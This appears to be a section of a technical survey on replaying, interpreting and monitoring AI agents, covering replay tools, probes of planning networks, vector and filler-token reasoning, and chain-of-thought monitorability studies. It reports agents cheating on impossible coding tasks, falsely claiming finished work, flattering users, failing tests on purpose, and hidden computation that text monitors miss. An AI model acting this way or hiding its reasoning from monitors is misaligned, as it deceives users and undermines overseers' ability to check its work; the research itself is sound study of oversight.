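*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of targeted changes with plain reruns. It studies systems in which several language-model agents share a task, and introduces SymTrace, a branching tool built for these systems.

SymTrace intercepts every model request and tool call and saves it with its result. It arranges these events in a graph that shows which ones depended on which. The graph can allow more than one order of events, so SymTrace also saves the order in which they happened. It stores all of this in a replay bundle, along with the task, the starting state and the settings. On replay, SymTrace restarts the system and checks the position and content of each request before it returns the saved result. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the point chosen for a repair, SymTrace applies the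 repair and the agents continue live.

Luan and colleagues ran three agent frameworks on 200 web tasks each and collected 536 failures. They first tried to reproduce the failures without repairing them. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the failure in 68% of attempts, and replaying up to the failing step reproduced it in 81%. Replay did no better because the failing step ran live and, in 71% of cases, followed only two or three recorded events. The web had also changed. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because of a rate limit. When the recording supplied at least nine events, replay's advantage over a full rerun grew to about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and an audit suggests it missed a few real matches.

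They then compared ways of fixing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
| Branch at a random event | 1 | 3.7% |
| Branch at the last event | 1 | 1.3% |
| Branch at a suspicious event, with a repair instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

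Even the few successes from starting again may not be repairs, because an agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next with no change to the system. Luan and colleagues reran each of 54 successful runs three times, and for 39 of them at least one rerun failed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agent never found the weather data, but in one rerun it answered 30%, said it was relying on general patterns, and passed because 30% was the expected answer.

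Some of the 20.1% may also be luck. Luan and colleagues didn't include a branch that restarted from the same suspicious event without the instruction, the control that Canale and Soulis later added. The low score for random events suggests that luck plays a small part, but a random event is often a poor place to restart. The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing the right event from the effect of the instruction.

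### Predicting which events are worth replaying

Testing every event in this way takes a lot of computation. For a run with 60 events, testing three changes to each event with 20 continuations per change requires 3,600 continuations, each of which may involve many model calls.

In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) tried to predict from the log alone which events would matter. They turned each log into a graph and computed 13 features for every event, such as how well connected it was, whether it wrote something to memory that later steps used, and how uncertain the model seemed. They then trained a set of decision trees on these features to rank the events. The data covered 163,815 events from 37 families of runs.

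On families they hadn't seen in training, the trees placed 93% of the events they should have found in their top five, compared with 73% for a simpler formula that gave each feature a fixed weight. Choosing five events at random found 45%, so the task is easier than it would seem from the 93% alone. The improvement over the formula was still large in some families, such as logs of programming tasks, where the trees found all of the important events and the formula found none.

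But "important" here means marked as important by a particular replay procedure, the oracle. It removed an event, replayed the rest deterministically, and measured how much the outcome and the path to it changed. Cha and colleagues kept this procedure fixed throughout, and they note that its labels depend on the type of change made and aren't absolute facts about causes. The oracle could mislead in the case of the invoice agent. With the faulty note removed, the agent may still pay invoice 1041 because it is older, so the oracle could rate the note as unimportant even though correcting it might change the payment every time. Mahale avoids removing steps because doing so puts the agent in situations it wouldn't normally meet.

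A prediction of this kind works best for choosing where to run continuations. An investigator can then run 200 instead of 3,600 and use their results as the evidence.

### Testing whether a checkpoint is complete

The results of a branch depend on the state it starts from. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes an agent that allocated laboratory tests using a file of predictions, some of which were faulty. The faulty values changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, because the old values were still in the agent's context. Restoring everything from before the read, including the visible history, the tools' variables and the files made from the faulty one, corrected all 39.

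A replay can also be missing something outside the agent's context. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), a coding agent took over a half-finished repair that depended on a database. It failed all five attempts when it started from scratch, and all five when it received only the earlier code changes. With a snapshot of the whole machine, it succeeded in four of five attempts. In the fifth, the database was there, but the agent declared the job finished too early.

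It would be better to know that a checkpoint is complete before relying on it. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, propose a test as part of a design for an assistant whose memory consists of one saved state that its user can read and edit. Write S(H) for the state the assistant has saved after a history H, and F(H, c) for what it does if c happens next. They require that, for any two histories,

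if S(H) = S(H′), then F(H, c) and F(H′, c) have the same probability distribution for every c

If two histories leave the same saved state, the system's later behavior must not depend on which one took place. Mehrotra and colleagues' continuation-equivalence also compares histories by their futures, but it uses the correct answers, while this condition uses the system's actual behavior.

To check that the saved state is complete, the tester saves it with the weights, loads both in a fresh process, and gives the restored system the same next input and random draws as the original. The next state and the model's scores before it picks an output should both match. If they don't, and rounding doesn't explain the difference, something outside the saved state affected the result, perhaps a hidden cache or a conversation window that the tester didn't save.

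A restored system has to be compared with the original run, because restored copies can agree with each other and still differ from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed sequence of decisions in place of a model. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position, and all 24 matched once it was saved too. The final task result was the same in every case, so comparing only the results would have missed the problem.

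Even when a reconstruction matches the original run, the match covers only the input that was tested. Liu and Lu found two reconstructions of one AppWorld run that agreed in every printed output, every database table and the test result. The run included 20 logins, which all produced the same access token in one reconstruction and a new token each time in the other. The program had printed only the first token, so its output didn't show this difference. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both reconstructions, which logged out with the latest token and tried to edit a playlist with the first. The edit failed in the reconstruction where all the tokens were the same, because logging out had cancelled the first token too, but it succeeded in the other.

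## Experiments on agents whose memory is never written as text

Replay tools mostly save things people can read, such as notes, messages and database entries. Some agents instead keep their memory as lists of numbers, and we can learn little from a perfect copy of those numbers until someone works out what they mean. Some of the most detailed attempts to interpret such memory involve small neural networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

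### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to plan many moves ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a version with four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 grid to find out whether a network had learned to plan from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

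Their network sees the whole board before each move. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square in a memory known as the cell state. The network runs through all three layers three times before it moves. If iₜ is the encoded board at move t and f is one pass through the layers, the state s changes like this:

sₜ,₀ = sₜ₋₁,  sₜ,ₙ = f(iₜ, sₜ,ₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3,  and  sₜ = sₜ,₃

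The network therefore starts each move from the state left by the previous one. After training, it always takes its highest-scoring move and solves 97.3% of new levels.

The game has no hidden information, so a log of the boards and moves is complete, but it can still leave the network's behaviour unexplained. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the network needs later. The network normally fails all of them, but it solves the vast majority if it has to stand still for a few moves first. Only the network's internal state changes while it waits, so the log shows the same board several times in a row, followed by a different push from the one the network would have made at the start.

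### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, so they tested for two pieces of information about each square. The first is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The second is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could assign the correct labels only after watching the rest of the game.

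They then trained probes to predict the labels. The smallest probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and has 160 weights. A larger one reads a 3 × 3 patch of squares and has 1,440. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board, since a probe might compute the coming moves by itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which combine how often a probe is right when it predicts a label with how many of the true cases it finds. These are the averages over the five labels, for the network's middle layer:

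| Prediction | Probe reads | One square | 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's next step onto the square | Cell state | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Player's next step onto the square | Board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Next box push off the square | Cell state | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Next box push off the square | Board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The first board and the network's weights determine every later move, so someone with both could predict the whole game by running the network. The low scores for the board therefore don't mean that it lacks the information. A simple probe can't do the network's computation, and the high scores for the cell state show that the network has already done it.

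The result also depended on guessing the right format. Bush and colleagues tried probes that looked for a list of future moves, such as "left in three moves' time". These probes read a layer's entire cell state and had 10,240 weights, but they were only slightly more accurate than the same probes applied to the raw board. An investigator who tried only these probes could easily have concluded that the network had no plan.

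### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affected the moves. They designed 200 levels where the player has a short and a long route, and 200 where a box does. The network normally takes the short route.

Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, and adding this list to a square's cell state pushes the network towards that label. The researchers added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of a similar size.

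| Layer changed | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan to choose its moves. The random lists sometimes worked too, and their success rates varied a lot between lists, so a single successful intervention would have been weak evidence.

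The network's plan can also explain some odd choices. In a few levels, the researchers removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route. The network sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one. When it kept the old one, a log would show it pushing a box along the longer route, and the cell state would show that it was still following a plan from before the wall was removed.

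### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another network with the same design plans. The 32 numbers per square in each layer form 32 grids, or channels, for a total of 96. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right.

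The network starts a plan by raising the values next to boxes and targets. Its weights spread each value to the neighbouring square, so that routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it, which lets another route replace it. When two routes need to move the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

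In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible in the channels after the first pass through the layers, but within about two moves one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the competing channels, both routes stayed active. The log contains only the chosen route. To see the rejected one, an investigator would need a copy of the state from before that route was suppressed.

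The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, it doesn't represent length at all. Routes grow by a few squares per pass, and a short one usually connects a box to its target first. They used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer route. Someone with only the log could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network compares lengths.

The researchers also tested the channels by erasing what each one had carried over from earlier. Erasing this from the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Changing a plan channel by hand controlled the next move more reliably than using a probe. It produced the intended change in box movements 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes, and in the player's own movements 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. The researchers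 explain this difference by noting that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict moves well and still partly misidentify which channels hold the plan.

Anyone with the weights and a log that begins at the start of the game can recompute the network's state. In Bush and colleagues' network, the state is 12,288 numbers, or about 49 KB per move at four bytes each. Explaining those numbers took far more work than recovering them, and Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels in their network. Researchers couldn't have explained the networks from their moves alone, because networks with the same outputs can have different mechanisms.

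### Agents with an explicit search tree

MuZero's search is easier to inspect than the Sokoban network's because each branch of its tree corresponds to a move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one simulation. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring branches until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree. It adds that position, uses the network to estimate its value, and updates every branch it followed with the estimate.

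The score of a move a is roughly

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before searching, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c is about 1.25 in DeepMind's *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022), which covers a later version for games with dice or other chance events.

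Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average value of 0.50, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.62. The network's initial probabilities were 60% for A and 10% for B. The scores are then

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.62

B: 0.62 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.73

so the next simulation tries B. The search started out in favour of A and is now shifting towards B.

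The program chooses each move with probability proportional to n(a)^(1/T), where n(a) is the move's final visit count and T is a temperature. If A ends with 420 visits and B with 380, the program plays A 52.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73% at 0.1, and always at 0. With counts of 790 and 10, it would almost always play A at any of these temperatures. If the log contains only move A, a reader can't tell whether the decision was a near tie or an easy one.

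DeepMind's code saves more than an action log does. For each move in a training game, it records the position, the move, the reward, the visit counts at the root of the search tree, and the search's estimate of the position's value. An investigator can use these records to see how close the decision was, but needs the rest of the tree to see which replies made a rejected move look bad.

Saving all of it takes a lot of space. If each hidden state has 256 grids the size of a chessboard, the states from 800 simulations take about 52 MB per move, while the visit counts at the root take less than 1 KB. Rebuilding the tree is often more practical. Each search begins with an empty tree and the recorded positions, so the investigator can rebuild the search for one move without repeating the others. This requires:

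- the positions up to that move, and the legal moves
- the exact weights
- the number of simulations and the other search settings
- the random seed or the random draws

The random draws matter because the program mixes noise into the network's initial probabilities during training games and may also choose its final move at random. Stochastic MuZero makes further draws during the search to simulate chance events. Rounding can matter too, since it could change which of two nearly equal scores is higher and send a simulation down another branch.

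It is easy to use the wrong weights by mistake, because the rebuilt search will still look normal. One version of MuZero searches old positions again with its newest weights. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this greatly improved learning from a limited number of Atari games, because the new searches gave better examples to train on. But an investigator needs the weights that were in use when the move was made, because a search with newer weights may reject the recorded move based on later training.

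Even the correct search tree explains only part of a decision. It can show that MuZero avoided a move because one reply led to a position with a low estimated value. But a neural network produces that estimate, and finding out why it was low takes the same kind of work as in Sokoban.

### Language models that reason in vectors

Some experimental language models do part of their reasoning without writing tokens. They feed the last layer's list of numbers, or vector, straight back in as the next input. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step as

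hₜ = F(x, e₁, ..., eₜ)  and  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the question, F is the model, hₜ is the last layer's output at the latest position and eₜ₊₁ is the next input. In a design called Coconut, g does nothing and the vector goes back unchanged. In another, CODI, g is a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to writing ordinary text.

One test question is how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages each at 20 pages a day. A model with written reasoning writes 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60 before it answers. A Coconut or CODI model writes only that the answer is 60, so even a full record of its tokens doesn't include the intermediate steps.

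Saving six vectors from GPT-2 small would take only about 18 KB, at 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number. Someone with the weights can also recompute the vectors from the question, apart from rounding errors. Either way, the investigator still has to find out what the vectors mean.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to interpret the vectors in small Coconut and CODI models. They listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to each vector, then searched these lists for the steps of a known correct solution. In one problem, the task was to find the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 ranked first in the lists for three of the vectors, in that order, which matches the expected calculation.

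They found a complete correct solution in up to 65% to 93% of the maths problems that the model answered correctly, depending on the model. They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution, which proposes a step, changes the question and checks whether the vector changes as that step would imply. The method produced a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a serious limitation for investigators, who will usually be looking at a wrong answer.

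### Vectors that don't drive the answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stopped the models' hidden reasoning early and made them answer immediately. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their vectors to give the same answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. Coconut evidently doesn't need its vectors to solve such puzzles, although earlier researchers had suggested that it solves them by exploring many paths at once in those vectors. On maths problems, however, the models did use at least some of the vectors.

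Aswal and colleagues found a more general problem with interpreting these vectors. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the vectors it would feed back with fixed, learned tokens. The pattern that had looked like a search through many paths also appeared in the control. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, the pattern reversed. Intermediate results of arithmetic problems were also easier to find in the control than in CODI. These patterns alone therefore can't show that a model reasons by feeding vectors back.

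The researchers then removed the vectors and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph puzzles: normal | Graph puzzles: vectors removed | Arithmetic: normal | Arithmetic: vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

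Coconut clearly relied on its vectors for arithmetic, while the version with mixed training stages did better without them. Aswal and colleagues ran models on a different question but restored the vectors from the original one. On arithmetic, this moved the output back towards the original answer in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. So vectors can influence a model's answer even if the model could have done as well or better without them.

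A chess experiment gives stronger grounds for doubt. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason in vectors before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the vectors with random noise, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no measurable difference before or after that training. Removing them did slight harm. Setting them to zero reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, but this was probably due more to how unusual an all-zero input is than to the loss of what the vectors contained. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is mostly in the weights. The experiment covers one model in one domain, and most of the evidence concerns whether moves were legal, not whether they were good.

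*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that moving the vectors along directions found by probes improved reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, without any change to the weights. This is good evidence that the vectors can affect an answer, but weaker evidence that their original contents explain the answer the model would have given without the change. To establish that, an investigator would have to change the vectors in the particular case and see whether the answer changes.

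### Monitoring without written reasoning

Losing the written reasoning may matter less if an investigator has access to activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. They gave models each question with and without a sentence suggesting an answer, and counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it made the model switch to the suggested answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

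The suggested answer was always correct, so the model's answer alone doesn't show whether the model copied it or worked it out. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy, because a model that repeats an unusual wrong answer from the hint has almost certainly copied it.

A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor. It worked for models with written reasoning, vector reasoning and no reasoning. Reading the written reasoning worked about as well in maths, where a copied answer often didn't follow from the steps before it. It helped less with everyday questions, because many explanations can support the same answer. Monitors trained on text decoded from the vectors also did well in maths but not on everyday questions.

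Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depends more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. They trained models of about a billion parameters to use hints, and the same behaviour may be harder to detect when it arises naturally. An investigator with only a text log couldn't use the best monitor, because it needs access to the model's internals.

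### Computation behind a row of dots

A model can also do hidden computation while it reads or writes ordinary tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3, between a question and the model's answer. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute.

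Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on one task but not on addition. The benefit seems to be fairly new in large models. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work by Lanham and colleagues that found none in the commercial models of the time.

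Models can produce the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples and told it not to reason in words. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

When the model had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first could be read from the activations early in the filler and the second later. In correct answers, the sum appeared just before the end of the filler. In wrong answers, both numbers were often present but the sum wasn't, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. A text log would show the same dots whether the answer was right or wrong.

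Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. For each question, they used the activations to list the 50 most likely tokens and had another language model interpret the list. That model identified the right values 82% to 94% of the time.

To check that the answer depended on this hidden work, they replaced the filler's part of the KV cache with the same part from another question. Both questions asked the model to add the same number, but to different facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96th among the model's possible next tokens to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler therefore influences the answer, but the model also uses other parts of its context.

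Unlike reasoning in vectors, filler dots are ordinary tokens, so a full token record contains them, and an investigator with the weights can recompute the activations by teacher forcing. The record must keep every dot because removing any would change the computation. Interpreting the activations may be harder outside these tests, which used problems with clear intermediate values. An agent's reasons for paying one invoice instead of another might not correspond to a few numbers or names.

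## Experiments comparing written reasoning with activations

Most language-model agents still write their reasoning in ordinary words. An investigator may have a record of only the agent's actions, of its actions and written reasoning, or of its actions, written reasoning and activations. Obtaining or storing the reasoning and activations takes resources, so it helps to know what each contributes.

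### Actions with and without the reasoning

The largest comparison of action logs with written reasoning is OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which used one language model to monitor others. The monitor read some or all of the record of a run and answered a question about the run, such as whether the agent had cheated. An action-only monitor received the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Another monitor received only the chain of thought, and a third received everything.

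OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) scored each monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it flagged by the share of other cases it correctly left alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The monitor that saw only the agent's actions had middling results. The one that saw only the reasoning did much better, and the one that saw everything did best. The paper reports that the reasoning had a substantial advantage over actions and outputs in almost every setting.

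To score a monitor, the researchers had to know the right answer. In some tests this was easy. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes the checks anyway, the agent must have cheated. It was harder when they added a hint to the prompt and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Comparing many runs with and without the hint gives a minimum for the share of hinted answers that the hint caused:

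(rate with the hint − rate without it) / rate with the hint

The same formula works for the invoice agent. If it pays 1041 in 95% of runs with the faulty note and 30% of runs without it, the note caused at least (95 − 30) / 95, or about 68%, of the payments to 1041 in runs with the note. These rates don't show whether the note caused Friday's payment. Guan and colleagues gave a monitor full credit for catching cases if it flagged at least the minimum share, so a good score doesn't prove that it flagged the right runs.

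The reasoning sometimes showed no sign of what the monitor was looking for. In one group of tests, the agent's tools failed or vital information was missing, and some agents claimed to have finished the task anyway. Such a claim takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it first. Monitors were also bad at detecting when a model had agreed with a user to please them.

Written reasoning can leave out steps and still be useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows this can follow the rest. The same article corrects an error in the original scores. During one training run, the model almost stopped failing tests on purpose, but the scoring penalised monitors for not flagging its ordinary mistakes. This made the monitors seem to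 get worse at spotting deliberate failures.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2025 tests, longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, but this may not hold across model generations.

Researchers have found the gap between actions and reasoning in other companies' models too. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions again did much worse than those with access to the reasoning. In several examples from the small model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, extra passes led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the hint, although the reasoning still did. These examples are illustrations the researchers picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

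Actions are more informative when an experimenter controls the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in mazes where it normally needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The agent's actions thus revealed a bias towards the key without any access to its reasoning.

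### Whose logs contain the reasoning

Many customers can't record a model's full reasoning because the provider doesn't send it. Guan and colleagues could test other companies' models only if their full reasoning was available, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. They left out Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 because those services returned only summaries. Providers can change what they return with any release, so an investigator has to check the policy for the exact model and date.

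A summary may be enough to show that the invoice agent relied on a note. But an investigator can't use it for teacher forcing, because it isn't the text the model processed. The provider could still recompute the activations if it kept the original tokens.

OpenAI also asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, such as whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy", with the original reasoning still in their context. This made the models easier to monitor, but much of the benefit came from the new reasoning they wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, and a customer whose provider hides the reasoning would see only the replies.

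### Decisions that are readable before the reasoning starts

A model's activations may reveal a choice before the model has written anything about it. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this on the choice between calling a tool and replying without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two task sets, When2Call and BFCL. For each model and task set, they trained probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool.

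They measured the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. Their accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and then rose to nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time, so most choices were predictable from the start, but some changed during the reasoning.

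The researchers then tried to change the choice. They averaged the early activations from cases with a tool call, subtracted the average from cases without one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the difference between the averages, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. This technique is called steering. The abstract reports that it flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the tasks. With the strongest push and reasoning switched on, the rates were:

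| Model | Tasks | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction flipped none, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, it wrote that the request was about music, not volume, but then treated the volume tool as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100. In another case, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, which the model could have searched for. When the researchers pushed it away from calling the tool,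 it wrote at length about whether it needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

Two other language models sorted the changed responses into categories. They agreed on the category for 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the model had either invented a fact to justify the call or noticed a problem and dismissed it. When the researchers prevented a tool call instead, the two models agreed on 88 flips, of which 61 involved long hedging or wavering and only 4 involved invented facts. So "rationalising" is a good description of the responses only when the researchers induced a tool call.

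An investigator who read these transcripts would find bad reasoning but no sign of the push that produced it, which is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a full explanation. The result doesn't show that models normally make up their reasons afterwards, because the researchers imposed this change from outside. They also applied the push throughout the reasoning, not just before it, so the flips show that this direction in the activations affects the choice at some point, but not that the model had already chosen before it began to reason.

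### A decision that forms during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, got a very different result with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning, and trained probes to predict the model's decision.

| Version of the model | When the probe reads the activations | Probe's AUROC | Text-only baseline |
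|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Before the reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| With reasoning | After the reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Trained to decide directly | Before the decision | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The baseline predicts the decision from the words in the conversation, giving more weight to rarer words. Before the reasoning, the probe was barely better than the baseline, and the difference was well within the variation between tests. The probe did no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and could predict the decision well only near the end. In the version without reasoning, it could predict the decision almost perfectly at once. That version had extra training for this task, so the two versions differ in more than whether they write out reasoning.

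The model may have already written its conclusion by the end of the reasoning, so the probe's high score at that point could reflect information that a reader could also get from the text. The baseline of 0.631 used only the conversation, so it doesn't show how well someone who also read the reasoning could have done.

Part of the disagreement with Esakkiraja and colleagues may come from the tests. Their study didn't compare its probes with a text-only baseline, although the request and the list of tools often make it obvious whether any of the tools will help. Their BFCL tasks also combined one collection where the tools don't fit the request with another where they do, so a probe might partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Mendi and Bent found this kind of problem in their own data. Most of the early signal disappeared when they compared only conversations of the same type,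 but on complete conversations a modest early signal remained beyond the baseline.

The tasks may also differ in how much reasoning they require. Without reasoning or extra training, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. It evidently needed the reasoning to make a sensible decision, whereas a model may be able to judge without reasoning whether a weather tool can answer a question about the weather. An early decision in one task is therefore little evidence of an early decision in another.

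The same figures show a risk in rerunning an agent to get a better record. If the invoice agent made Friday's payment with reasoning switched off, rerunning it with reasoning on might produce a clear explanation, but the model would also behave very differently from how it did on Friday.

### What it means to beat a text-only baseline

A probe that clearly beats a word-counting baseline detects something that isn't obvious from the words. But for an ordinary transformer with a full token record, the activations can't contain information missing from the text, because they are computed from it.

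If x is the full token record, h(x) is the activations the model computes from it, and g is the probe, then the probe's prediction is g(h(x)), which is a calculation on x. The best possible prediction from the text is therefore at least as good as the best possible prediction from the activations. Word counting predicts less accurately than the activation probe because it can't do the model's calculation, and the probes on the raw Sokoban board fell short for the same reason. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who has the number may be unable to find them.

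The probe's advantage shows what the model has already computed. This can be particularly useful to a monitor that has to act before the agent does. It also matters to a customer who has the tokens but not the weights, and so can't repeat the computation.

Written reasoning has a similar advantage over the prompt. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the "uplift" from reasoning as the accuracy that an ideal monitor, one that knows the system perfectly, gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt. If the model always chose its most likely token, an ideal monitor could work out the reasoning from the prompt, and the uplift would be zero. Real monitors can't do this, so they gain a lot from reading work the model has already done. With random sampling, the reasoning also shows which of many possible routes the model took.

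None of this applies to an input and action log. Friday's log lacks the note, so the activations contain information that the log doesn't. A study that compares a probe with an incomplete log might find a large advantage for the probe that would disappear if the log included the missing text.

### Probes for tool use and memory

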